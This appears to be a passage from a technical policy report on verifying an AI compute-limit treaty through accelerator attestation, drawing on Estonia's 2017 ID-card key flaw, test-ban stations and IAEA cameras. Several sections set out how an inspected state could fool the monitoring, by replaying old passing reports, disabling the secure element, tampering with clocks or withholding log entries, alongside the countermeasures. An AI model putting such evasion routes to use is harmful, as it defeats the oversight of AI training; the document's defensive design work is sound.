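The volunteers protect the key against a few dishonest insiders more than against a government. Both sites are in the United States. Mueller notes that the American government gave up its oversight of ICANN in October 2016, but the government could still send agents into both buildings. The smartcards are in the same buildings as the modules, so agents who drilled open the boxes might not need the volunteers. A treaty should therefore keep its signing equipment in different countries.

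There are two ways to do this. In the simpler one, each authority has its own key and a device's certificate carries separate signatures. In the other, the authorities divide a single key. For a three-of-five rule, they can hide the key in a formula with two random numbers, a and b:

f(x) = key + ax + bx²

Each authority receives the value of f at a different point. Any three values determine the formula and hence the key, while two are consistent with every possible key. (In practice, the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number.) Rebuilding the key would briefly expose all of it to one computer, so cryptographers have devised threshold signatures, in which the authorities compute a signature together without assembling the key.

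A threshold signature is compact but typically doesn't reveal which three authorities took part. Separate signatures are probably better for a treaty, because they would show which authorities colluded to sign a false certificate.

Joint signing also has to cover the individual devices. If five states jointly certified one inspection office, which then certified chips with its own key, a single corrupt official there could certify fake devices without the involvement of any of the five. To avoid this without holding a separate signing ceremony for each of 100,000 devices, the authorities could put every device's public key in a Merkle tree and each sign the final hash. Proving that device 4471 was on the jointly signed list would take 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. Each authority would first have to check the list against its own inspection records, because signing a hash supplied by someone else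 without checking it would add no protection.

### Several certificates for the same chip

Two states can both certify accelerator 4471 using a single secure element. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, has drafted a specification for provisioning device identities that allows this, with contributions from engineers at AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom. Under the draft, the chip keeps certificates from several authorities in separate slots, and whoever requests a report chooses which certificate the chip uses. American and Chinese inspectorates could each request the certificate under their own country's root and check the chip's signature without accepting the other's root.

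Under the current standard, a laptop could imitate a chip by signing a certificate request with its own key. The draft therefore puts the request inside an envelope signed with an attestation key that already has a certificate, usually from the maker. The envelope also includes a fresh nonce from the authority.

The envelope also lists what the chip used to derive the key, such as owner-programmed fuses or particular firmware. An authority can use this to decide how much its certificate should cover. If it certifies a key derived from approved firmware, the certificate stops working when the firmware changes, but the Open Compute Project warns that it will work again if the owner restores the old firmware. A verifying state that discovered a flaw in that firmware would therefore have to revoke the certificate, even if the owner had installed an update.

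The draft's sections on discovering a chip's keys and on confidential computing are still empty, and revocation is outside its scope. The draft is mainly for data-centre operators who want one root for equipment from many makers, or protection if a maker's root is stolen. The maker also has to support the extra slots, which Nvidia doesn't do on all its hardware.

### Certifying accelerator 4471 after an inspection

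A verifying state could use the draft's method during a visit. Caliptra's field identity key would be a sensible one to certify, since it survives firmware updates. The procedure might look like this:

1. Inspectors find 4471, compare it with the inventory and check its seals.
2. Both states program their shares of the field entropy, and the chip restarts.
3. The inspectors connect their own computer and send a nonce. The chip returns its new public key in a signed envelope.
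4. The inspectors check the envelope's signature against the maker's root, and the chip's original key against the list that both states received from the factory.
5. The verifying state's authority signs a certificate for the new key, and the inspectors load it into a free slot.
6. Before they seal the machine again, they request a report under the new certificate to confirm that it works.

From then on, the verifying state can check 4471's reports against its own root, but in step 4 it still relies on the maker. The inspectors can see an accelerator and read a reply from a cable, but they can't see where the private key is. The maker's signature is their main evidence that the key is inside a genuine secure element and not in a small computer hidden in the server. If the maker had certified a fake device, the verifying state would certify it too.

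The Open Compute Project calls this trust "point-in-time" because it only has to hold at the moment of certification. Suppose the verifying state certifies chip 4471 on 3 March and a thief steals the maker's root key on 1 June. The verifying state can keep accepting chip 4471, but it can't use the usual process to certify a chip that arrives on 10 June. If the thief had stolen the key in February without anyone noticing, they might already have used a false device to obtain a genuine certificate from the verifying state.

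Timed calculations and destructive inspection of a random sample could reduce this dependence, although a calculation would show only that an accelerator was present, not that it held the key. The verifying state's own certificate would protect it least when a company from the rival state had made the chip. The certificate would protect against later thefts of that company's root key, but not against a secure element that the company had built to leak its keys.

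### When an authority leaves

An authority that can certify chips might also control what runs on them. In OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, a chip's owner has keys that approve firmware. According to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the maker or the previous owner has to endorse a new owner's keys, but the maker can't unlock a chip that belongs to someone else. If a treaty gave the owner's role to an inspectorate, neither the maker nor the inspected state could replace the inspectorate without its consent.

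This would be a useful protection until the inspectorate closed or its government left the treaty. The chips would then keep running the last firmware the inspectorate had approved, but nobody could update them or transfer them to a successor. OpenTitan's design allows a fairly simple solution. The command that releases a chip contains a number that stays the same while one owner holds the chip, so the inspectorate could sign a release for every chip on the day it took control. A neutral country could keep the signed releases and hand them over only under conditions that both states had agreed on in advance.

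## Estonia's identity cards: revoking compromised keys under a treaty

No matter who holds the root key, the authorities below it will sometimes have to withdraw certificates from honest devices whose keys have become unsafe. Estonia had to do this in 2017 for more than half of its 1.3 million people, because a flaw in the chip in their identity cards allowed outsiders to calculate a card's private key. Estonians use the chip to sign documents and to log in to about 5,000 public and private services.

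### How to calculate someone else's private key

The cards used RSA, a long-established signature scheme. An RSA public key contains a large number, N, which is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key, but finding them is impractical if both are large and random.

The chips came from the German company Infineon, whose software library saved time by building primes to a pattern. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, worked out the pattern from keys that the chips had produced, without seeing the library's code:

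p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

M is a known number, the product of all the primes up to a certain size, and "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. Only k and a differ from one prime to the next, which leaves too little randomness. In a 512-bit key, for example, each 256-bit prime has only 99 random bits.

Estonia's cards used 2048-bit keys. Cybernetica, an Estonian company that helped with the repair, explains that an attacker who tried every value of a would need about 2²⁵⁴ guesses. Nemec and colleagues replaced M with one of its divisors, which preserves the pattern but leaves only about 2³⁴ (17 billion) guesses. They estimated that breaking one key would take at most 141 years on one processor core, or about $40,000 of rented computing, and half that on average. A thousand cores would finish within 52 days.

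Stealing accelerator 4471's private key normally requires access to the chip or to a copy kept by its maker. With a flaw like Infineon's, an attacker can work out the private key from the public key alone. The verifying state could then forge 4471's reports too, because it already has the public key to check them.

The flaw also affected remote attestation, since many computers' trusted platform modules used the same library. Nemec and colleagues tested 41 laptop models and found that about 24 percent produced weak keys. Each module has an identity key that nobody can replace. An attacker who calculated it could certify their own attestation key and use it to sign false reports about the computer's software.

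Official certification had not caught the problem. The library had been in certified products since at least 2012, and Infineon supplied it for certification only in compiled form, without the source code.

### Nine months from discovery to suspension

The researchers found the flaw at the end of January 2017, told Infineon on 1 February and agreed to keep it secret for eight months, according to *Public disclosure*, a notice from CRoCS, the Czech laboratory that led the work. Estonia learned of it 210 days after Infineon did, on 30 August, when the researchers emailed the general address of its computer emergency team. Prime Minister Jüri Ratas said the manufacturer had not notified the country (ERR News, *Ratas: Manufacturer didn't notify Estonia of ID card security risk*). A 2018 review by the state's Information System Authority (RIA), *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID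 Vulnerability*, concluded that vendors and international warning channels had failed Estonia.

The government told the public about the flaw in early September. It also restricted access to its database of public keys, according to an official statement quoted in Schneier's *Security Flaw in Estonian National ID Card*. Restricting access was sensible, although it could not stop anyone who had already copied the database.

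On 16 October, the researchers announced the flaw but withheld the attack method. The police and border guard board, which issues the cards, said the same day that it saw no reason in the findings to suspend certificates, according to RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card* (2017). The cabinet decided to suspend certificates on 2 November, the day the researchers were due to present the full method. The board suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards on 3 November, 65 days after the first warning.

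RIA knows of no case in which someone exploited the flaw to misuse a digital identity. This is reassuring but does not rule out misuse, because a signature made with a calculated key looks the same as a genuine one.

RIA lists ten other places whose identity documents used the flawed chips, including Slovakia, Austria, Spain and Taiwan. In ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president*, Estonia's former president complained that other countries were staying silent about the flaw.

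### New keys for old cards

Estonia requires each card to generate its own keys, so the authorities could not send out replacement keys. Cybernetica estimated that replacing the cards would take at least a year, because the state would have to choose a new chip, then test, certify and buy it. But the existing chip could also generate keys for elliptic-curve signatures, which the flaw did not affect, so engineers wrote an update that switched the cards to those keys. RIA says the damage would have been much worse if the cards' firmware had not contained several cryptographic libraries.

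Cardholders could install the update from 31 October, at home with a card reader or at a police service point. The existing home system had not been designed for so many cards at once, so for the first weekend of the suspension the authorities limited it mainly to people who needed their cards at work every day, especially in medicine, rescue services, courts and law enforcement (RIA's *From Friday noon remote updating will only be available to those who* (2017)). Another 18,000 cards could not accept the remote update at all, according to ERR News' *18,000 people unable to update their ID cards remotely*.

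About 40,000 people had renewed by the evening before the suspension (AFP, *Estonia blocks electronic ID cards over identity-theft risk*, 2017). A week later, about 180,000 had renewed, 144,500 of them remotely (ERR News, *Ratas: ID card update capability must be improved*). The total reached 327,000 on 8 December (RIA, *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis*, 2017) and 471,000 on 28 March (RIA, *ID-cards can be renewed until late Saturday night*, 2018). By then, 339,000 had renewed remotely and 132,000 in person. Remote renewals averaged about 16,000 a day in the first nine days, while in-person renewals at service points averaged about 890 a day over five months.

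Anyone who had not renewed lost the card's electronic functions on 3 November, though the card remained valid as an identity document. Some people could use Mobile-ID, a separate system on their phones, which had about 160,000 users by December. On 1 April 2018, the state permanently revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 cards. According to RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018), only about 30,000 of their holders had used them electronically in the previous year. RIA counted 494,000 renewals in the end. The renewed and revoked cards total more than the 760,000 suspended, probably because RIA's count of renewals includes people who renewed before the suspension.

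Suspending the cards on the day of the first warning would have protected better against forgery. But *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020), a thesis based on interviews with 41 experts, explains that revocation would have disrupted health and tax services, government document exchange and financial transactions. Estonia instead relied for two months on keys it knew were weak while it prepared the repair. A state verifying treaty compliance might be unwilling to accept two months of verdicts signed with such keys.

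### From one bad key to a stolen root

The identity cards also had smaller failures. Parsovs (2020), in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, found that the manufacturer had generated some private keys outside the chip and in several cases had put the same key into different people's cards. In one case, a corrupted public key made it possible to recover the entire private key. Estonia invalidated the certificates of about 12,500 cards that did not meet security requirements and offered physical replacements (ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*).

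The right repair depends on which key has failed.

| Compromised key | What the authorities have to withdraw | How honest chips recover |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's key | That chip's certificate | The chip gets a new key, or its owner replaces it |
| The keys of a whole product line | The certificates for all the affected keys | Each chip generates a new key by another method, if it has one |
| The maker's firmware-signing key | Every chip's permission to accept that key | Each chip blows a fuse and loads firmware signed with a new key |
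| An intermediate authority's key | The authority's certificate | A new authority certifies the same chip keys again |
| The root key | The root, from each state's own list | The states exchange a new root key in person |

A stolen intermediate authority key can be easier to recover from than a flaw in a product line, even though the thief can use it to certify devices that don't exist. The chips' own keys are still secret, so a new authority could sign 100,000 certificates in minutes, provided the states had a reliable list of public keys from before the theft. After a flaw like Infineon's, every chip needs a new key. If a chip's root seed has leaked, as can happen with AMD's versioned keys, no update will help.

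Revoking certificates doesn't protect against a stolen firmware-signing key, because the chips would still run whatever the thief signed. A chipmaker can prepare for this by storing the hashes of, say, four signing keys in each chip, with a fuse for each. If someone steals the first key, the maker signs an update with the second, and the update blows the first key's fuse. The chip will never accept the first key again, even after a restart or a factory reset.

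An owner who wanted to run the thief's firmware would not install the update, so the verifying state needs evidence that the fuse has blown. Caliptra derives its attestation key partly from the set of firmware keys that a chip accepts, so in a similar design the chip's certificates could show the change. The number of fuses also limits how often a chip can recover, so if there are four keys, the maker can lose three.

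### Ways to withdraw a certificate

The oldest method is the revocation list. It is small enough to send anywhere, since 100,000 serial numbers take about four megabytes. But if the authority issues a list every week, recipients may keep accepting a revoked key for up to seven days. Sites without a connection also need someone to deliver the list.

An online status query, such as the one Nvidia's service provides, gives a more recent answer about a single certificate. The verifying state must decide beforehand what to do if no answer arrives. If it accepts the certificate anyway, a thief can keep using a stolen key by blocking the query. If it rejects the certificate, every chip will fail verification when the authority's server is down.

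Short-lived certificates need neither a revocation list nor a status query. If each certificate lasts seven days, the authority can make a stolen key useless within a week by not renewing its certificate. Renewing certificates for 100,000 chips every week means issuing about 14,300 a day, which is easy for a computer. But under a treaty, the authority can also shut out its rival's whole fleet within a week by not renewing any of its certificates, and can blame a technical fault.

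When a chip derives its attestation key from its firmware, an update changes the key, so the old certificate no longer matches the chip even if no one revokes it. If the old firmware was flawed, the authority should still revoke that certificate, because the owner might restore the old firmware and because anyone who used the flaw to copy the old key can keep signing with it after the update.

### Revocation as a weapon

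The authorities that issue website certificates already revoke them for reasons other than stolen keys. On 13 June 2026, the Japanese authority GlobalSign revoked certificates it had issued to Russian companies. TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers* explains that new industry rules effectively required authorities to screen applicants against American and European sanctions lists. About 22,000 Russian domains used GlobalSign certificates that month, according to IPinfo's *GlobalSign is Revoking SSL Certificates for Russian Websites*. Let's Encrypt, the largest free issuer, also began requiring applicants to confirm that they are not under comprehensive American sanctions (Linuxiac's *Let's Encrypt Certificate Rules Now Include U.S. Sanctions Warranties*).

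TechRadar's *Russia creates its own TLS certificate authority to bypass sanctions* describes how Russia had created its own certificate authority after earlier sanctions stopped its websites from renewing certificates. IPinfo found that hardly any sites use it. An accelerator's owner might not even be able to set up an alternative authority.

Under a treaty, a state could announce a serious flaw in its rival's chips just before a summit, and the rival would have to stop work or operate chips whose verdicts no longer counted. Keeping a real flaw secret could be just as useful. An inspected state that discovered how to calculate its chips' keys could forge passing verdicts for years. A verifying state that made the same discovery could save it to fake a violation later.

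Infineon kept the flaw secret for eight months to give companies time to prepare repairs. Under a treaty, a maker that told only its own government would give that government eight months to exploit the flaw. A fairer rule would require anyone bound by the treaty to tell both states at the same time, within perhaps seven days of confirming a flaw. Both states could then exploit it, but each would know the other could too, and inspectors could start checking machines immediately.

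Nobody can enforce this rule against a secret government laboratory. It would work better for companies and outside researchers, who could protect themselves by sending both states a hash of their findings on the day of discovery. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but if the researcher later publishes the findings, anyone can check that the researcher had them on that date.

Authorities that issue website certificates also have to explain late revocations publicly. SHECA, a Chinese authority, missed a revocation deadline on 13 October 2025 and asked for eight more days, according to its incident report to Mozilla, *SHECA* (wangjiatai, 2025). A treaty could require any authority that delays a revocation to give a similar explanation and a new deadline.

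### Who may suspend, and on what evidence

Estonia could suspend its cards' certificates, while other countries whose cards had the same flaw revoked theirs. Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) credits the option to suspend with helping to preserve trust and keep services available. Suspension would be even more useful between states, because they could act on a warning without first agreeing that it was true.

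| Who can withdraw a certificate | Likely abuse | Response to a real flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The maker alone | Its government orders a false revocation or a delay | Quick, if the maker's government wants it to be |
| The verifying state alone | It rejects its rival's chips whenever this is convenient | Quick |
| Both states together | The inspected state protects keys that it can forge with | Slow, or none |
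| Either state can suspend for 14 days, and a joint panel with a neutral chair decides on revocation | Repeated suspensions for weak reasons | Quick at first, then dependent on proof |

The last arrangement seems best, provided a state cannot suspend the same chips twice on the same evidence. The treaty could also make a state pay for the inspections if the panel rejects its claim.

A state that says it can calculate a rival's keys should be able to prove it. The panel could choose five chips at random and ask the state to sign a fresh nonce with each chip's key. At Nemec and colleagues' prices, breaking five 2048-bit keys would cost about $100,000 on average. Their own evidence was a little weaker than this test would provide. They broke randomly chosen keys of 512 and 1024 bits, but for 2048 bits they generated 137,000 keys, picked the 24 that needed the least work and estimated the cost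 of the rest. A hostile government could have disputed the result because they picked the easiest keys.

Five correct signatures prove only that the state has the keys. A maker that had kept copies could produce the same signatures and pretend to have found a flaw. The panel also needs to see the method and have its own experts repeat it. For Infineon's flaw, this would have been easy, because the researchers published a test that recognises a weak public key in microseconds. The test caught all of three million weak keys and flagged none of a million sound ones.

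The treaty also has to say what a suspended chip may do. Shutting it down would give the owner's rival a reason to provoke suspensions, and letting it run unchecked would give the owner one, as in a dispute over certifying a new chip. A reasonable compromise is to let the chip run under substitute inspection and disregard its verdicts. Refusing that inspection would violate the treaty.

### Verdicts signed before the discovery

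Estonian digital signatures carry time stamps. Cybernetica explains that signed documents kept their value because the stamps let owners show that they had signed before information about the flaw became available. This rule is fair for contracts, since a private forger probably could not have exploited the flaw earlier. It is too lenient for a treaty because, as with AMD's root seeds, the inspected state might have found the flaw before it became public.

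The choice of cut-off date would matter a great deal. These are the possible dates in Estonia's case.

| Last date on which signatures are safe | Assumption about forgers |
|---|---|
| October 2014, when Estonia began issuing the cards | Someone may have known about the flaw from the start |
| January 2017, when the researchers found it | Nobody found it before them |
| 30 August 2017, when they warned Estonia | Neither the researchers nor Infineon leaked it |
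| 2 November 2017, when they were due to present the method | Nobody could use it without the published details |

If 100,000 accelerators signed one verdict a month, choosing the first date instead of the last would put about 3.7 million more verdicts in doubt. Most of them would probably be true, so the verifying state could not treat them all as violations. It would do better to class them as unsupported and look for other evidence from the same period, such as inspectors' visits, electricity records and intact seals.

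The inspected state could also dismiss any "fail" from that period as its rival's forgery. Time stamps would not settle the dispute, because they show when a signature existed but not who made it. A joint log in which both states recorded every report on the day it arrived would at least stop either from backdating new forgeries.

### Two hundred days without valid keys

Suppose a similar flaw forces the states to suspend 100,000 accelerators, and inspectors have to visit each one to certify a new key. If they can certify 500 a day, the work takes 200 days. The average chip waits 100 days, so the fleet spends about 10 million chip-days without a valid key. If each chip can perform 4 × 10¹⁴ training operations a second, the waiting chips could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. This is nearly four times what the same number of chips could perform in thirty days while staying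 just under the invented treaty's limit.

The best evidence for this period may come from the chips. A flaw like Infineon's lets outsiders imitate accelerator 4471 but does not change the chip itself, which can keep counting its operations. When inspectors reach it on day 140, it can sign the count for all 140 days with its new key. The verifying state would then learn, though late, of a violation it would otherwise have missed. This only works if the counter keeps running through the suspension, the seals are intact, no attacker could have altered the firmware, and the flaw did not also expose the secrets that protect the stored count.

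The states could also switch off the chips that are waiting and confirm this with electricity meters at each site. This would provide strong evidence, but at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 10 million idle chip-days would cost about $480 million. Meters would provide much weaker evidence about chips that remained in use, because they show how hard the machines are working but not whether the work is permitted.

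Inspectors could shorten the dangerous part of the wait by starting with the largest groups of connected chips, much as Estonia put doctors and police officers first. If 20,000 of the accelerators were in clusters big enough for a forbidden training run, inspectors would finish those in 40 days. Combining the other 80,000 into one large run would be harder, but might still be possible.

Remote renewal would make the biggest difference. At the pace of Estonia's first nine days, renewing 100,000 chips would take about a week. But a chip can't use its compromised key to certify its new one, because a forger could do the same. It needs a second key that the flaw has not exposed. Caliptra 2.0 could provide one, because it produces two signatures that use different mathematics. If the elliptic-curve keys were compromised, the verifying state could accept new ones certified with the chip's ML-DSA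 key, provided the two keys were not derived from the same compromised secret. An accelerator with secure elements from two makers could also use one element's key to certify a new key for the other, as long as the makers had not both used the same library.

### How often this could happen

People found software flaws much faster in 2026 than in 2025. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded vulnerabilities by 13 November (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). The monthly totals in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add up to 106,057 for January to November, compared with 47,801 for all of 2025. November had 17,223, nearly six times as many as November 2025.

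VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of this increase to AI tools that search code for flaws. Some of it comes from record-keeping, because two organisations that catalogue vulnerabilities, including VulnCheck, expanded their work and added old entries (Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026)). The article's forecast of about 66,000 CVEs for 2026 has already proved far too low.

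VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, a share that has stayed steady. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig 2026, in *Google*). The number exploited is growing much more slowly than the number discovered. But these counts include only attacks that someone noticed, and a state forging treaty verdicts would need only one suitable flaw and would try hard to hide its attack.

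Most of the new records concern ordinary software and don't affect a chip's keys. Many firmware flaws would need only an update and a new minimum version, not a visit from inspectors. The totals therefore don't measure how often the keys in a treaty's chips would be compromised, but they suggest that the treaty's designers should plan for more than one such event in a decade.

If one flaw a year forced inspectors to recertify all 100,000 accelerators at 500 a day, the average chip would lack a valid key 27 percent of the time. With two flaws a year, evenly spaced, inspectors would still have 8,750 chips left from the first flaw when the second arrived, and the average would rise to 54 percent. Remote renewal at 16,000 chips a day would reduce the average for two flaws a year to less than 2 percent.

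## Nuclear monitoring: dated and fresh reports from disconnected sites

Renewing a chip's keys remotely requires a connection to the chip, as does the basic check, in which the verifying state sends a nonce and gets a signed reply within seconds. A military or other high-security data centre may not allow one. Nuclear inspectors have experience with parts of this problem because they rely on instruments that run for months on another state's territory and sign their own measurements.

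### Test-ban stations that sign their data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, but much of its monitoring network already works. The treaty provides for 321 stations, which record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive material. Many states run the stations on their own territory, so they maintain instruments that might expose their own secret tests.

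Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012) explain in *CTBTO* how the treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, protects the data. Each station signs its data with a private key inside tamper-resistant hardware. A seismic station typically sends it in frames of less than ten seconds. In the newer format, each sensor's data has a signature, the whole frame has another, and a sequence number lets the data centre spot missing frames. The centre should receive 97 percent of the data within five minutes. Stations store at least a week of data in case the connection fails.

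The frames also report whether the station's clock is synchronised and whether anyone has opened the equipment vault. A manual from the seismic instrument maker Guralp Systems lists separate warnings for a broken seal, equipment that has moved, a satellite receiver that is off and a clock error of a millisecond or more.

A security token at the station generates the key pair, and only the public key goes to the CTBTO's certificate authority, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014). If a signature fails verification, the data centre doesn't use the data to detect explosions. Station operators still request certificates themselves, and in April 2026 the CTBTO held a course to teach them how (CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*).

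*Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, by Crawford and Chadwick, describes how mutually distrustful states designed a system like this. The paper doesn't name the organisation, but it is probably the CTBTO. A team at the station watches the equipment generate its keys and signs a message containing the public key. Several officials at a key centre must then approve the request before the authority issues a certificate. The designers also considered threshold signatures. However, many member states worried about spreading encryption technology and preferred a signature scheme that could not encrypt, and the designers found no practical threshold version of that scheme.

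A host state can still cut a station's connection, but the missing data would raise an alarm. The state can't fill the gap with old frames, because they contain information that reveals a replay. The CTBTO also compares each station's signals with those of the rest of the network. A station that replayed last week's recordings would show none of today's earthquakes, which its neighbours would record. Since nobody can predict an earthquake, it works rather like a nonce sent to every station at once, but accelerators have no natural equivalent.

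### Cameras that inspectors visit every few months

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, faces conditions closer to those of a disconnected data centre. According to its website, the IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors. Some send their data in real time, while others store it until inspectors arrive.

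A 2011 IAEA equipment guide gives about 90 days as the usual time between visits. The agency therefore runs each new unattended system for at least 90 days at headquarters before installing it. At sites without remote monitoring, one of its multi-camera systems saved images to a removable disk, which someone carried to a review station. That system could run for about 48 hours without outside power, and a portable camera for up to 100 days.

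The newer cameras keep the image sensor, the critical electronics and the keys in a sealed core. Because these cameras use public-key signatures, a state can check the images without being able to forge them. Some IAEA seals send laser pulses around a loop of optical fibre and record every opening and closing of the loop.

American engineers at Sandia tried several designs before finding a good way to manage the keys in a similar device, a battery-powered monitor for containers of nuclear material (Coram, Hymel and colleagues, *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*). In the first version, staff loaded a secret key that was also stored on the inspectorate's computer, so anyone who copied the key could forge messages. The second version generated its own key pair but sent the public key over the facility operator's network, where the operator could have substituted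 another. In the third, a device the inspectorate controls signs the public key before the monitor is installed.

If the monitor detects tampering, it destroys its keys and switches to a default key. The inspectorate can recognise that key and knows that something has happened, whereas silence might only mean a flat battery. A later version puts a counter in every message (Brotz 2019, *CoCIM Data Authentication*).

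A signature can't show that a camera was looking at a live scene. Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues point out in *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance* that a clock in the picture proves little, because its owner can set it to any time. They propose shining coloured lights on the scene in an unpredictable pattern and checking that the same pattern appears in the images. They built a mock-up with four colours of light but had not yet automated the check. The pattern works as a nonce that an old recording can't contain, but the inspectorate needs a trustworthy device on site to choose it.

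### Valid signatures with the wrong time

Both agencies' methods depend on accurate clocks, but the CTBTO's stations have not always met the required accuracy of ten milliseconds. In *Modeling of Timing Errors at Seismic Arrays*, Ackerley (2023) compared recordings of distant earthquakes from different sensors at the Yellowknife array in Canada. The timing of some sensors was off by up to 0.4 seconds, 40 times the limit, between 2014 and 2020. The cause is unknown, but Ackerley found no errors after a firmware upgrade in April 2020.

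A much larger error affected KMBO, a station in Kenya. Users who requested its data for a particular time received recordings shifted by two hours. They reported the error in November 2014, and it took nine months to resolve, partly because it didn't appear at the data centre in Vienna, according to an account published by the CTBTO.

Neither account suggests cheating. An error of 0.4 seconds would not matter for a limit on thirty days of training. A two-hour error might, because it could make a report appear older than the nonce inside it, which the verifying state might take as evidence of forgery. The parties should therefore agree on how large a clock error to treat as a fault.

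### A month without a connection

Suppose accelerator 4471 is in a disconnected military data centre that inspectors visit every thirty days. The owner could save a "pass" from day 3, train a forbidden model and hand over copies of the old report on day 30. The owner could also find a way to run the accelerator with its secure element switched off, then claim that the whole machine had been off for repairs. If a test-ban station stopped transmitting, staff at the treaty's data centre would notice within minutes, but a disconnected site transmits nothing between visits, so nobody would notice the gap until the next one.

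Sokolov notes that RFC 9334 defines three ways to show that a report is fresh: nonces, timestamps and epoch identifiers. Counters, linked logs and secure clocks can fill some of the gaps.

| Tool | What it can establish | Main limit at a disconnected site |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | The chip signed the report after the nonce was created | A courier may need days to carry it in and the reply out |
| Timestamp | The date on the chip's clock | Anyone who controls the clock controls the date |
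| Epoch number | The chip signed after the number's release | The report could come from any time in that epoch, and the owner can hold back a new number |
| Counter | The order of reports and whether any are missing | It gives no dates |
| Hash-linked log | Nobody has removed, changed or reordered earlier entries | The owner can hold back the newest entries |
| Secure clock | How much time has passed since someone set it | It drifts, and stops if it loses power |

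Inspectors can send a nonce from their own computer during a visit and get an answer in seconds, but the answer covers only the chip's present state and whatever history it has kept. Leaving thirty nonces for the coming month wouldn't help, since the owner could use them all on the first day.

An epoch number is a value that one sender broadcasts to every chip at regular intervals, such as daily. Each chip includes the latest value in its reports, so 100,000 accelerators can share one broadcast instead of each receiving a separate nonce. The values must be unpredictable or carry the sender's signature. Otherwise, the owner could guess that "epoch 13" follows "epoch 12" and supply it early.

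In a hash-linked log, each entry includes a hash of the one before it:

entry n = (verdict, time, counter, hash of entry n − 1)

The chip signs every entry. If the owner deletes entry 220, the hash in entry 221 no longer matches any entry. But the owner might restore an old backup of the log that ends at entry 220 and let the chip write a different entry 221. A hardware counter that can only increase prevents this, because it would already have reached, say, 230 when the restored log stopped at 220. The counter must be inside the secure element, not on a disk that the owner can replace.

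### Twenty parts per million

Quartz clocks keep time well enough for a treaty if nobody interferes with them. A clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by

86,400 seconds × 0.00002 = about 1.7 seconds a day

This drift adds up to 52 seconds in thirty days and about 10.5 minutes in a year. An accelerator that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could do about 2 × 10¹⁶ in those 52 seconds, or 0.002 percent of the invented treaty's limit of 10²¹. If inspectors reset the clock at each visit, the drift would hardly matter.

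Deliberate interference would matter much more. An owner who replaced the quartz crystal with a signal generator could make the clock run at double speed. The chip would then count thirty days after only fifteen and issue a new allowance of training operations twice as often.

Inspectors would notice at the next visit if the chip's clock was two weeks ahead of theirs. But an owner could run the clock at double speed for ten days and at half speed for the next twenty. It would show the right time on day 30, although some log entries would be misdated by up to ten days. Inspectors therefore also need evidence from outside the chip about the days between visits.

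### Dating a report from both sides

A random value and a hash can show that the chip signed a report between two known times, even if the chip's own clock is wrong. Suppose the verifying state publishes a new random value at noon on 3 March, and the chip includes it in a report. The chip must have signed the report after that, because nobody at the site could have known the value earlier. At noon on 4 March, the site sends out a hash of the signed report, and both states record it. The signed report must have existed by then, because nobody could later construct a different report with the same hash.

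The report can stay at the site until inspectors arrive. Its hash doesn't reveal the verdict, because an outsider who hashed both "pass" and "fail" would also need the chip's signature to get a match. Publishing the random value also protects the inspected state, because its rival can't later deny having released it.

The remaining uncertainty depends on what crosses the site's boundary between visits. The table assumes that inspectors visit on day 0 and day 30, exchange random values and hashes on both days, and want to date a report the chip signed on day 12.

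| What crosses the boundary between visits | Earliest possible date | Latest possible date | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Day 0 | Day 30 | 30 days |
| A new random value enters daily | Day 12 | Day 30 | 18 days |
| A hash leaves daily | Day 0 | Day 13 | 13 days |
| Both | Day 12 | Day 13 | 1 day |

If the site receives random values but sends nothing out, the owner can save the values for later. It could turn off the secure element for 17 days, beginning on day 12, then turn it back on and have it sign 18 reports in an hour, using the saved values in the right order. The counter and the linked log would both look correct. During those 17 days, the accelerator could perform about 5.9 × 10²⁰ unrecorded operations, well over half the allowance. A secure clock with its own battery would put the true date on all 18 reports, but only if the owner hadn't tampered with it. If the site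 had to send out a hash every day, the owner would have to produce each report on time, and a missing hash would raise an alarm the next day.

Neither exchange requires a cable. An officer could hear a 64-character random value on the radio and type it in. The site's computer could combine the hashes of a thousand reports in a Merkle tree, and the officer could read the 64-character root hash over the telephone.

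### What the counter reveals at the next visit

Accelerator 4471's counter stood at 212 on 3 March. If the chip signs one report a day, the owner should have 30 reports, numbered 213 to 242, when inspectors return on 2 April. When the inspectors send a nonce, the chip's reply should be number 243. If it is number 246, three numbers are unaccounted for. The owner may have discarded three failing reports, or a fault may have used up the numbers. The treaty should require the owner to explain the gap, because otherwise the owner could discard a failing report without penalty.

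Without the live reply, the owner could withhold the newest reports, because reports 213 to 239 would not show that the chip had also signed 240, 241 and 242.

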